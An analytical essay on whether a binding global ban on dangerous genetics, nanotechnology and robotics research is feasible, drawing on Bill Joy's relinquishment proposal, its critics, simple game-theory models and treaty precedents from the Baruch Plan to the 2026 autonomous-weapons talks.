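# Could a global ban on developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics work?

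## Bill Joy's proposal and what a binding ban requires

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* magazine. He called on humanity to give up its most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He named this relinquishment, which meant limiting both the development of a technology and the pursuit of the knowledge behind it. The essay started a long argument among technologists, much of it about whether a ban was feasible. Several of Joy's best-known critics shared his fears but replied that governments would never agree to such a ban and could not enforce one. The question of feasibility returned between 2024 and 2026, when scientists and campaigners tried to stop work on mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all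 known life uses) and on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in almost all intellectual work).

### Why Joy grouped the three fields

Joy shortened genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to GNR. By genetics he meant genetic engineering, and his main fear about it was that an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory might make a new plague. Nanotechnology, he told Casey Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, is any engineering at the scale of a nanometre, a billionth of a metre. He feared the molecular assembler, a machine that would build objects, possibly including copies of itself, by placing molecules one at a time. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was likely within 20 years, but they remain hypothetical in 2026. He used robotics to include artificial intelligence. He expected that by 2030 manufacturers could build computers a million times as powerful as the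 personal computers of 2000. He thought this would make an intelligent robot possible, and that such a robot would soon be making copies of itself.

Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which have little in common as sciences, because they share three features that set them apart from nuclear weapons. He stressed self-replication most. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus or a self-copying machine can spread from a single release and do harm far beyond its initial effect. In the extreme case, which nanotechnologists call gray goo, self-copying machines escape control, outcompete natural life and reduce the biosphere to dust. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had described this danger in the 1980s, and Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could cause it.

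Companies were developing GNR for the market, whereas governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories. A government can end a weapons programme by closing its own laboratories, but to end commercial research it has to stop firms that expect to profit from it.

GNR also relied on knowledge rather than rare materials. A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which somebody has to mine, refine and guard, so inspectors can look for it. Joy expected that a small group with the right information and ordinary equipment could make a GNR weapon, and he called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction."

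Later that month, in an interview for Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), Joy listed seven ways these technologies differ from nuclear technology, and said that all of them made regulation harder. Besides the three above, he named the speed of progress, the impossibility of recalling something deadly after its release, the blurring of the line between machines and life, and the difficulty of predicting any particular outcome. His critics cited several of the same facts to argue against him.

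### From failed shields to relinquishment

Joy proposed relinquishment after rejecting two alternatives. One was to colonise space, which he dismissed because most people would stay behind and the dangers might follow the colonists. The other was to build defences. Drexler had proposed an "active shield", a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that nothing could prevent such a shield from attacking the biosphere itself, much as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He believed shields against engineered diseases and robots would either come too late or do at least as much harm as the technologies they guarded against. He also told Walker that an attacker needs only one virus to get through, so a defender has to stop every virus, including those nobody has yet seen.

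Joy concluded from this that relinquishment was "the only realistic alternative". The failure of shields does not establish that, because relinquishment might fail too, so he needed separate evidence that countries can give up a dangerous technology. He cited the US decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. By his account, the reasoning was that these weapons took enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy, so an American programme would end up arming rogue states and terrorists. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then extended the principle to other countries.

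The precedent shows that a great power can judge itself safer without a weapon. It is weaker support for giving up GNR, because the United States renounced one use of biology but kept the science and the industries that depend on it. Joy's essay also includes less encouraging cases. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which grew out of a proposal to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency, was never adopted, and the US Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests shortly before the essay was published.

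Joy acknowledged that verification, or checking that parties keep to an agreement, would be difficult, but thought the problem "not an unsolvable one". He argued that verification is hard in proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden activities from legitimate ones. Nuclear technology was easier to monitor because its civilian and military uses were reasonably separable and bomb tests gave off measurable radioactivity. GNR lacked these advantages. Enforcement would therefore need a regime like that for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as physical sites. Companies would have to open proprietary work to outsiders, presumably in return for new protection of their intellectual property. Citizens would lose some privacy. Scientists and engineers would have to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report violations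 even at great personal sacrifice.

Joy's model, the Biological Weapons Convention, was a poor one to extend. The public-policy scholar James Hughes points out in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007) that the convention had no mechanism for investigation or enforcement. Joy was asking governments to extend to all of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics an inspection system that they had not yet managed to build for biological weapons alone.

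### The critics, and what they took Joy to mean

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions about intelligent machines first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that abandoning broad areas of technology would drive the work underground and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on it. The philosopher Max More argued in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that the world's six billion people would never agree to give up such large medical, material and military benefits. He was writing for the Extropy Institute, a think tank that championed these technologies. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in an interview quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, said that unless a ban is completely effective, only those who ignore it will have the technology. Hughes argued that governments have never found it politically feasible to prohibit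 a dual-use technology, one with both beneficial and harmful uses, and he proposed global regulation instead.

These men took Joy's warnings seriously. Kurzweil wrote that he often found himself defending Joy against people who called the technologies impossible, and Hughes thought the threats real enough to "warrant dramatic action". Although More considered genetic engineering an insignificant danger by comparison, he worried about nanotechnology and runaway AI. They disagreed with Joy about the remedy, but they were not all responding to the same proposal.

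Joy wrote of limiting "the technologies that are too dangerous" but never listed them, and More took him to mean genetic engineering, molecular nanotechnology and robotics, "and all associated fields". Kurzweil described relinquishment as the "wholesale abandonment of certain fields of research". In his *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, he objected to the suggestion in Joy's essay that nanotechnology is a single field that people can simply relinquish.

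Joy gave some grounds for reading his proposal as a wholesale abandonment of all three fields. He compared them to Pandora's boxes, and he wanted to limit knowledge as well as devices, which is hard to do without limiting the science that produces it. But there is more evidence that he wanted to give up only some technologies within each field. His essay cautiously approves of golden rice, which was genetically engineered to supply vitamin A. It refers to verifying the relinquishment of "certain GNR technologies", and its rule about telling forbidden work from legitimate work makes sense only if legitimate work continues. In the Salon interview, Joy praised what genetic engineers were doing. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Regulation* reports second-hand that he supported the institute's guidelines for the safe development of nanotechnology, which would be unlikely if he wanted to abolish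 the field. Kurzweil, a few paragraphs after accusing Joy of advocating wholesale abandonment, wrote that they agreed that technology should progress and differed on the "granularity" of relinquishment. Kurzweil's own "fine-grained" version would give up particular dangerous designs and keep the field.

Joy may have had no list to give. He wrote that humanity would first have to agree on what it wanted and where it was going, and only then might it understand what it should relinquish. The two readings imply different bans. A ban on whole fields would be comparatively easy to police, because any laboratory working in the field would be breaking it. It would also outlaw established industries. By Joy's own account, more than half of the world's soybeans already contained genes spliced in from other forms of life. A ban on selected experiments would require much less of governments, but inspectors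 would have to tell forbidden experiments from permitted ones in the same laboratory. By Joy's rule, the selective ban, which he probably intended, is the harder one to verify.

Joy's later proposals moved away from prohibition. He told Salon that society would have to restrict people's actions, information or tools, and suggested unpublished patents, which would let a company own a discovery about a virus without disclosing it to everyone. He doubted almost at once that anyone could enforce a largely secret patent. The Harvard Crimson reported that in a talk the following month he stopped short of proposing a body to govern technology. At a conference in Maine, he recommended an oath for all scientists, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told*. In a *New York Times Magazine* interview, summarised in Heron's *Bill Joy in NYT*, he also proposed requiring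 businesses to insure against catastrophe if their peers considered their research risky, and giving guilds of scientists the authority to withhold dangerous information.

By 2006 Joy preferred insurance to regulation. In remarks to *New Scientist* quoted in KurzweilAI's *How much do we need to know* (2006), he said that if the cost of doing business included the price of a possible catastrophe, the most dangerous products would become too expensive to sell. In a conference talk that year, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about* (2006), he said that trying to regulate the problems away probably would not work. He asked instead for limits on access to certain information and for laws that would hold scientists and business people personally responsible for the consequences of their work. He also announced that his venture-capital firm had raised $200 million for defences against pandemics,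 but conceded that more technology would not solve the problem he had described in *Wired*. He did not set out the terms of a treaty in any of these proposals.

### The five tasks of a binding ban

Turning relinquishment into binding law requires defining the forbidden research, getting governments to agree, applying the ban to companies and scientists, detecting secret work and punishing those who do it.

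A ban must first define what it prohibits, because the other tasks depend on that definition. A legislature cannot base a criminal offence on the words "too dangerous", and an inspector cannot use them to recognise a violation. States must also agree to the ban, because a treaty binds only those that join it. A country that stays out (a non-party) may continue to host research that its neighbours have given up, and a company that dislikes the ban at home can move there.

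A treaty is an agreement between governments, so even in member states it does not ordinarily bind researchers, firms or universities directly. Each government must therefore pass national laws that make the forbidden work a crime, require licences for work that comes close to it, control exports, and allow officials to enter laboratories and examine records. These laws bind people and companies on the state's territory and, where the law says so, its citizens abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, obliges each member to pass criminal laws against the activities it forbids and to apply them to private persons as well as officials.

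The United Nations Security Council provides another route, since it can place duties on all states at once. Hughes cites its Resolutions 1540 and 1673, which require every state to keep technologies that can produce weapons away from non-state actors (companies, groups or individuals not acting for a government) and to report on what it has done. These resolutions bind even countries that have signed no treaty, but they still work through national law, which Hughes saw as their weakness. He wrote, without giving a count, that some countries faithfully bring their domestic rules into line with international agreements on technology but most do not. If he was even roughly right, many laboratories could continue banned work even if every country signed the ban.

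Joy was not consistent about which private actors mattered most. He told Salon that he was not worried about commercial companies, because managing many firms with disastrous technology in their laboratories would be difficult but conceivable, while managing every person in the world would not be. But he told Walker that an ordinary business venture with an unforeseen outcome worried him more than any megalomaniac. The two fears call for different laws, because licensing and inspection suit a company, which has premises, accounts and something to lose, but do little about a person working alone with a computer and a bench, whom the authorities would first have to find.

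A ban requires detection and punishment both within countries and between them. A government can search laboratories on its own territory and prosecute scientists who break the law. If the government runs the banned programme itself, or chooses not to look for one, other states must find the work and respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, force. Hughes observed in 2007 that advocates of a supranational force able to enforce world law had made little progress with United Nations members.

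## What research the ban would prohibit

Joy never settled which research humanity should give up, and much of a ban's feasibility depends on that choice. Governments could prohibit a whole field, such as nanotechnology; a sub-field, such as molecular nanotechnology, the branch that would produce assemblers; or single designs and experiments, such as a machine able to copy itself in the wild. A wider ban is easier to police, but each country loses more by joining it.

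Joy thought it was easy to tell forbidden work from legitimate work on nuclear weapons, partly because governments could confine the military research to national laboratories such as Los Alamos. The distinction was less clear than he suggested, because the nuclear power industry also produces material for bombs. Hughes describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency increasingly had to investigate states that used power generation as a cover for weapons programmes. The agency's inspectors could at least look for uranium and plutonium, but Neil Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, points out that a mature nanotechnology could use carbon, which is readily available.

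### What a ban on whole fields would cost

A ban on genetic engineering would end medical treatments as well as crops. In 2000 Kurzweil could already cite human insulin, which manufacturers make with engineered microbes. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had licensed more than 40 cell and gene therapies, including products made from cord blood. One of them, Casgevy, approved in December 2023, treats sickle-cell disease by editing the patient's own blood stem cells.

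The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and more than 4.6 million in use. Joy's "robotics" includes AI, so a ban on the field would also halt the AI industry. Stanford University's AI Index estimates that companies worldwide invested about $252 billion in AI in 2024.

The most detailed count for nanotechnology is in *The Big Downturn?* (2010), a survey by ETC Group, a campaign organisation that wanted much of the industry halted. It reported that governments had spent more than $50 billion on the field by the end of 2009, that more than 2,000 enterprises were researching or making nanoparticles, and that at least 1,600 products were on sale. Estimates of the market ranged from $12 billion to $224 billion a year, and the group thought the lower figure was closer to reality.

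These sums measure the cost of banning a whole field, including welding robots, which threaten nobody's survival. They therefore overstate the cost of the narrower ban that Joy probably wanted.

Governments would also be giving up this research to prevent machines that mostly do not exist. Nobody has built a self-replicating molecular assembler. According to *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, there is little consensus on whether such manufacturing is feasible or when anyone might develop it. Theorists have designed systems of self-assembling parts that would copy any finite shape, but only in mathematical models. No robot copies itself without people to run the factory and supply the parts. AI has advanced much faster, and companies sell systems that write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, though none yet fits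 the definition of superintelligence. Genetics is the exception, since biologists can already alter dangerous viruses and bacteria, but it is also the field where a general ban would most directly deprive patients of treatment.

Kurzweil also objected to banning whole fields because, he argued, nanotechnology is "simply the inevitable result of a persistent trend toward miniaturization" across all of technology. Manufacturers in many industries make their components smaller for commercial reasons, and if they continue for long enough they reach the scale of molecules. Their projects are many and have different goals, so a government could not stop this work by closing a single project. An advanced computer chip, for example, contains structures only a few nanometres wide, and a ban on engineering at that scale would shut down the factories that supply every other industry with computers.

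Kurzweil extended the argument to technology in general by quoting the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski. Kaczynski wrote that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, because progress in medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and risks were closely linked but disagreed with Kaczynski about which were greater.

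The difficulty of defining nanotechnology supports him. A treaty would need an agreed definition before it could ban the research. Jacobstein notes that if the word covers everything smaller than 100 nanometres, most of chemistry qualifies. The ETC Group sets the threshold at 1,000 nanometres, and it complained in 2010 that the 60 or more governments with national programmes still had no agreed definition.

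The objection that dangerous research is entangled with useful research is weaker against narrower bans. Chemistry and chip-making share tools and knowledge with work that might lead to a self-copying machine, but nobody will produce such a machine by accident while making smaller transistors. Someone has to design it deliberately. Kurzweil's own fine-grained version of the ban would be pointless if dangerous work couldn't be separated from the rest.

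### Banning a sub-field, and the ETC Group's moratorium

Jacobstein, who revised the Foresight Institute's safety guidelines over several years, divides nanotechnology into three kinds. Most products sold as nanotechnology are nanomaterials, such as very strong forms of carbon, and their main danger is possible toxicity. Productive nanosystems would be molecular-scale machinery for making other things, and in 2006 he thought they might take more than a decade to develop. Autonomous replicators would be machines that could copy themselves unaided. A ban on molecular nanotechnology would prohibit productive nanosystems and autonomous replicators but not nanomaterials.

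This would spare nearly all of the existing industry. Jacobstein still opposed adding productive nanosystems to the weapons treaties, arguing that they resemble chemical technology more than chemical weapons. He would consider adding specific weapons made with them.

In 2002 the ETC Group called for a wider prohibition, "an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials", and for a global review of their effects on society, health and the environment. It was worried about toxicity, and cited a meeting at the US Environmental Protection Agency where participants heard that nanoparticles were turning up in the livers of laboratory animals. The Foresight Institute's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials* reported the call under the mock heading "from the ban-it-first-ask-questions-later dept."

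ETC Group repeated its call to stop new products in one part of nanotechnology when it published *The Big Down*, an 80-page report, in January 2003. The trade publication Semiconductor Digest noted that the report also proposed shutting down all research and development in another part, molecular manufacturing.

Neither halt took place. In *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003), the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a policy group that studied the risks of advanced nanotechnology, rejected stopping all research and development.

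In July 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported on a year-long study of nanotechnology that the government had requested. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Royal Society addresses nanotechnology* (2004), the academies saw no justification for a moratorium on research, given appropriate regulation. They thought self-replicating machines were too distant to concern regulators, but worried about manufactured nanoparticles and recommended steps to reduce the risk. The campaigners at ETC Group welcomed those recommendations as a vindication in their *UK Report* (2004).

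The industry meanwhile kept growing. By the ETC Group's own figures, the number of governments with national programmes rose from just over 30 in early 2003 to at least 60 in 2010, and yearly spending rose from about $4 billion in 2002 to probably more than $20 billion. The group was still calling for its moratorium in 2010 and wrote that hundreds of studies had found harmful effects from nanoparticles, but it also concluded that governments had invested too much to retreat.

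The failure of the moratorium on nanomaterials roughly fits the cost argument, since the moratorium threatened products that dozens of governments were paying to develop. The failure of the proposal to stop molecular manufacturing is harder to explain that way, because it threatened hardly any existing business. One reason may be that the academies considered self-replication a remote danger. Officials who share that view have little reason to ban the research, and narrowing a ban to reduce its economic cost does not persuade anyone that it is needed.

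The group's later wording also shows how easily a ban on a sub-field can cover things it wasn't aimed at. The ETC Group website calls for a ban on "self-assembling nanomaterials". Self-assembly means that molecules arrange themselves into a structure, as soap molecules do in water, not that the structure can copy itself. The fatty particles that carry the active ingredient of the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 form this way, so the ban, taken literally, would prohibit those vaccines.

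### Permitted and forbidden work in the same laboratory

Banning single experiments avoids most of these drawbacks, but it makes Joy's rule about verification hardest to satisfy. Hughes describes an accident that shows the problem in genetics. Australian researchers altered the mousepox virus to create a contraceptive for mice, a plausible way to control a pest. They found that the new strain killed every mouse it infected.

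Suppose a treaty permitted work on viral contraceptives but banned making a virus deadlier. The permitted and banned projects would have involved the same virologists, virus and equipment, and followed the same steps until the mice died. Before that, even the researchers would not have known that they were doing banned work.

The treaty's drafters could try to define the offence by its purpose, but the Australians' purpose was innocent. They could define it by method and prohibit altering viruses to carry new genes, but doctors use such viruses in gene therapy. If they defined it by result, scientists would learn that they had broken the law only after they had created the dangerous strain. A workable rule would probably require experts to review risky experiments in advance, and in the Australian case the reviewers would have had to foresee what the researchers had missed. Hughes points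 out that a complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would also hold back defensive work on vaccines and detectors.

In AI, a treaty might permit a system that writes ordinary business software and forbid one that designs its own more capable successor without human direction. The developers of both would hire the same engineers, rent the same chips and begin by training a large model on much the same data. AI research consists largely of writing and testing software, so progress on the permitted system also advances the forbidden one. The two systems differ in degree, and developers usually measure that difference by testing a model after training it. A recent draft treaty on superintelligence therefore limits computing power, which officials can measure before training begins.

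The two nanotechnology examples are hypothetical, but the line between them is clearer. Jacobstein would permit a factory made of special-purpose molecular tools, each fixed in place and doing one job. A tool removed from this factory would be as inert as "a light bulb pulled from its socket". He would have developers avoid autonomous replicators, which he defines as machines that contain both all the machinery needed to build a device like themselves and all the instructions for doing so, along with the means to interpret them.

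Engineers would need many of the same skills to build the factory and the replicator, including making and positioning molecular parts. Jacobstein concedes that a determined group could, with considerable difficulty, turn safer replicating systems into autonomous ones. But an inspector with the machine and its plans could check for both properties without judging anybody's intentions. No similar check would distinguish the Australians' contraceptive from a weapon.

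### Fine-grained relinquishment and the broadcast architecture

Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment depends on such differences. His main example was a set of guidelines that a dozen people, including Drexler and Merkle, began at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The central rule in the version the Foresight Institute published the following year is that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." It lets researchers study molecular manufacturing, and even replication, in a controlled setting.

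The guidelines list several ways to build the rule into a machine. Designers can make it depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, so that it stops working if it escapes. They can give it a termination date. If it carries a description of itself, they can encrypt the description so that any copying error scrambles all of it, which prevents the machine from evolving through small mutations. They can also have it keep a record of its copying for auditors.

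Kurzweil would also ban replicators that contain their own codes for self-replication. Merkle's broadcast architecture would comply. Earlier designs for self-copying machines carried a complete set of plans on board, but Merkle's separates the constructor, which builds, from the computer that holds the plans (Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*).

A central computer, which can be an ordinary machine large enough to see and switch off, translates the plan for a product into a long series of elementary movements. It broadcasts these one at a time, for example as pulses of pressure, to a great many constructors. The commands are very simple. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example of moving an arm one nanometre to the left. Each constructor carries out the command and waits for the next, without storing the series. By the end of the broadcast, every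 constructor has built the product, and if the product is another constructor, their number has doubled. The constructors stop building when the computer stops transmitting, so one that escaped from the laboratory would have the tools to copy itself but no instructions.

Freitas and Merkle call this arrangement "inherently safe" because the constructors cannot function on their own. Engineers would also have practical reasons to choose the permitted design, which matters for compliance. A constructor without a memory is smaller and simpler, and its operators can switch it to a new product by changing the broadcast.

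The safeguard protects against accidents better than against misuse. Whoever controls the computer can order as many copies as the supply of materials allows, and a builder who wants an autonomous replicator can add the missing memory and the machinery to read it. Jacobstein admits that a sophisticated and determined adversary could circumvent most controls of this type. No one has tested the rule, because no assemblers exist. Researchers lose almost nothing by renouncing a machine they cannot build, so their support for the guidelines is weak evidence of what they would do once they could build one.

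The broadcast architecture also can't be used in genetics, where the danger is most immediate. Kurzweil wrote that it is "impossible in the biological world" because living things carry their own instructions. A cell has a similar arrangement, but all of it is inside the cell. As Freitas and Merkle observe, the nucleus holds the master plans and sends out chemical messages, which up to ten million simpler structures called ribosomes follow to make proteins. When a cell divides, it copies its DNA and passes a full set of plans to each daughter, so an escaped bacterium takes both the constructor and the computer with it, and nobody outside can cut off its instructions. Kurzweil suggested that nanotechnology might eventually replace DNA and supply a cell's codes from outside, but that would require technology at least as advanced as the assembler.

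Biologists can also make organisms that need an artificial nutrient to survive. In 2015, teams led by George Church at Harvard and Farren Isaacs at Yale reported that they had engineered gut bacteria to depend on synthetic amino acids, which the bacteria could not obtain in nature. Such bacteria should die if they escape, so the method is useful for containing legitimate work. It doesn't protect against an organism whose maker leaves the dependence out, and it cannot make an existing pathogen safe. Genetics has no general design rule that separates safe replicators from dangerous ones, so a narrow ban on genetics research has to name particular organisms or experiments, as the campaign against mirror life does.

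## Whether governments would agree

Even a precisely defined ban would bind only the governments that joined it. In his reply to Joy for the Extropy Institute, More put the chances of global relinquishment at "practically zero". He cited the medical and military benefits at stake, and noted that nuclear weapons technology had spread even though it was terrifying and relatively easy to detect. Hughes argued from the history of nuclear, biological and chemical arms control that complete prohibition of dual-use technology has never been politically feasible. He added that governments would want to keep up defensive research against countries that stayed out of a ban or cheated.

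Hughes is right about whole technologies, but governments have agreed to narrower bans. The biological and chemical weapons conventions outlaw weapons without banning biology or chemistry. His history is therefore good evidence against a ban on entire fields, but much weaker evidence against the selective ban that Joy probably intended. More's point about medical benefits is also much weaker against a selective ban. More's point about military power still applies, because a narrow ban may prohibit what an army most wants.

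### A game between two governments

Suppose two rival governments must each decide whether to develop a dangerous technology without knowing what the other will choose. If both abstain, each gets a payoff of 3. If both develop it, each gets 1, because they have spent money and taken risks without gaining an advantage. If only one develops it, that government gets 4 and the other gets 0. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such payoffs.

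| One government's choice | Payoff if the other abstains | Payoff if the other develops |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 3 | 0 |
| Develop | 4 | 1 |

If its rival abstains, a government scores 4 by developing and 3 by abstaining. If its rival develops, it scores 1 by developing and 0 by abstaining. Whatever its rival does, each government does better by developing, so both score 1 when they could have scored 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to abstain doesn't help, since each side would gain by breaking it.

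More's pessimism fits this game, but the result depends on the payoff of 4, which assumes that a country is best off when it alone has the technology. Joy rejected that assumption when he cited the American decision to give up biological weapons. An engineered plague could infect the population of the country that made it, and a self-copying machine that escaped would be as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else.

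Suppose this danger reduces the payoff for developing alone from 4 to 2. A government that is sure its rival will abstain now prefers to abstain too, since 3 is more than 2. If it is sure its rival will develop, it still prefers to develop. When it is unsure, its choice depends on the probability, *p*, that its rival abstains. On average, abstaining is worth 3*p* and developing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Abstaining is at least as good when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 1/2. Mutual restraint is then stable as long as each government thinks the other is at least as likely to abstain as to develop. Mutual development is stable too, so two governments that both prefer restraint may still race because they distrust each other.

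The threshold of 1/2 depends on the payoffs. If developing alone is worth 2.5, each side must think the other is at least 2/3 likely to abstain before it will abstain itself. If developing alone is worth 3, it must be certain. The threshold also rises if falling behind is a disaster. If abstaining alone is worth −8 instead of 0, and developing alone is still worth 2, the required confidence is 9/10. A government that fears conquest by a better-armed rival may therefore refuse a ban even if it believes the technology is dangerous to everyone.

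Even in the first version of the game, the two governments can have reason to cooperate if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each will abstain until it catches the other developing. A government that cheats then gains one point in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses two in every later year (1 instead of 3), so cheating leaves it no better off as long as it values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. This holds only if the other government notices the violation and can still catch up. It fails for a technology that gives the first country to build it a permanent lead, or that does irreversible damage the first time it escapes.

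### When every country must comply

Joy's ban would involve far more than two governments. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett describes "weakest-link" problems, in which the result for everyone depends on the country that does least. His leading example is smallpox. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and until health workers stopped the disease there, every other country had to guard against its return. A ban on self-replicating technology is also a weakest-link problem if a single release is enough to cause a catastrophe.

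The two-government game can be extended to more countries. Suppose a country that abstains gets 3 only if every other country abstains too, and the other payoffs stay as in the second version. Abstaining is then worthwhile for a government only if it sees at least a 1/2 chance that all the others will abstain. If countries decide independently, a government in a ten-country game must be about 93 per cent confident in each of the other nine. With 20 countries the figure is about 96 per cent, and with the 193 members of the United Nations it is about 99.6 per cent.

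Countries don't decide independently, so these figures are only a guide. If the strongest powers join a ban and press others to follow, confidence in all of them can rise together. Countries without the necessary laboratories or computers also pose little immediate threat. The weakest-link problem is therefore milder for advanced AI, where the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else, than for genetics, where many countries have capable laboratories. Eradicating smallpox was also easier in that no country gained anything by failing, whereas a country that breaks a technology ban may gain a weapon or an industry.

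### The Baruch Plan and the non-proliferation treaty

An early attempt to ban a dangerous technology worldwide began in June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from the uranium mines onward. The Americans would give up their bombs once the controls were in place, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted countries to outlaw and destroy the bombs first and then agree on controls. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

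Joy quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought that Baruch had doomed the plan by insisting on sanctions, but that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. The dispute over the order of steps suggests why. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to halt its bomb project and admit inspectors while the Americans still had their weapons. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Each government was asking the other to accept the position with a payoff of 0 during the transition. The vote of ten to none for Baruch's plan couldn't help, because the Soviet Union, one of the two countries that mattered most, had abstained.

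The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded because it required less of governments than a global ban would. The UN General Assembly commended it on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it came into force in March 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Many of the countries that renounced nuclear weapons were also protected by a nuclear-armed ally.

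More was partly right about the spread of nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and built bombs, and North Korea built them after announcing its withdrawal. But nine countries have nuclear weapons in 2026, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy warned in 1963 might have them in the 1970s. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Most governments that could have built bombs have chosen not to, partly because of the treaty and partly because bombs are expensive and alliances made them less necessary.

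This bargain would be hard to copy for GNR. The great powers accepted the treaty partly because it let them keep their own weapons. A similar exemption would defeat the purpose of Joy's ban, since a replicator that escaped from an American or Chinese laboratory would be as dangerous as one from anywhere else. Sharing the peaceful technology, as the treaty promised, would also be difficult when the peaceful and dangerous versions require the same skills. Poorer countries would probably still insist on it. Hughes reports that talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention stalled partly because developing countries wanted the agreement to help them acquire biotechnology for peaceful purposes.

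### The cloning treaty that became a declaration

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning humans to produce babies. No government defended this kind of cloning, and none stood to gain an economic or military advantage from it. So More's objection hardly applied, and a treaty should have been easy to agree on.

The negotiators disagreed about how much the ban should cover. The United States, Costa Rica and their supporters also wanted to prohibit the cloning of human embryos for medical research. Other countries, including Britain, wanted each government to be free to permit it. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter for two years. The Assembly later shortened the delay to one year, but in November 2004 the committee gave up on a treaty and turned to a declaration.

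The General Assembly adopted the non-binding United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life", wording that governments can interpret as they please. Britain and China voted against it, and Britain said its research would continue.

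Supporters of the wider ban lost their chance to outlaw the one practice that everyone condemned because they also tried to outlaw another that some governments valued. Drafters of a GNR ban would be tempted to widen it too, because wider bans are easier to police.

### Autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons by adding protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

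UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. In October of that year, 163 states supported a resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. The convention's members then met in Geneva for a five-day review conference. Beforehand, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiating a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict these weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Several formal meetings were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026).

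The delegates negotiated through the night and reached a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. Both reactions are fair, because governments agreed to draft an instrument for the first time in more than a decade of talks, but they haven't promised that it will be binding.

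The consensus rule may not fully explain the delay, because the same convention had already produced a ban under that rule. In October 1995 its members adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army was known to have used them in battle. Both the United States and China had been developing such weapons, which were cruel but of limited military value. The protocol forbids using or transferring them, but not developing them, and it lets armies keep the lasers they need for measuring distances and guiding bombs.

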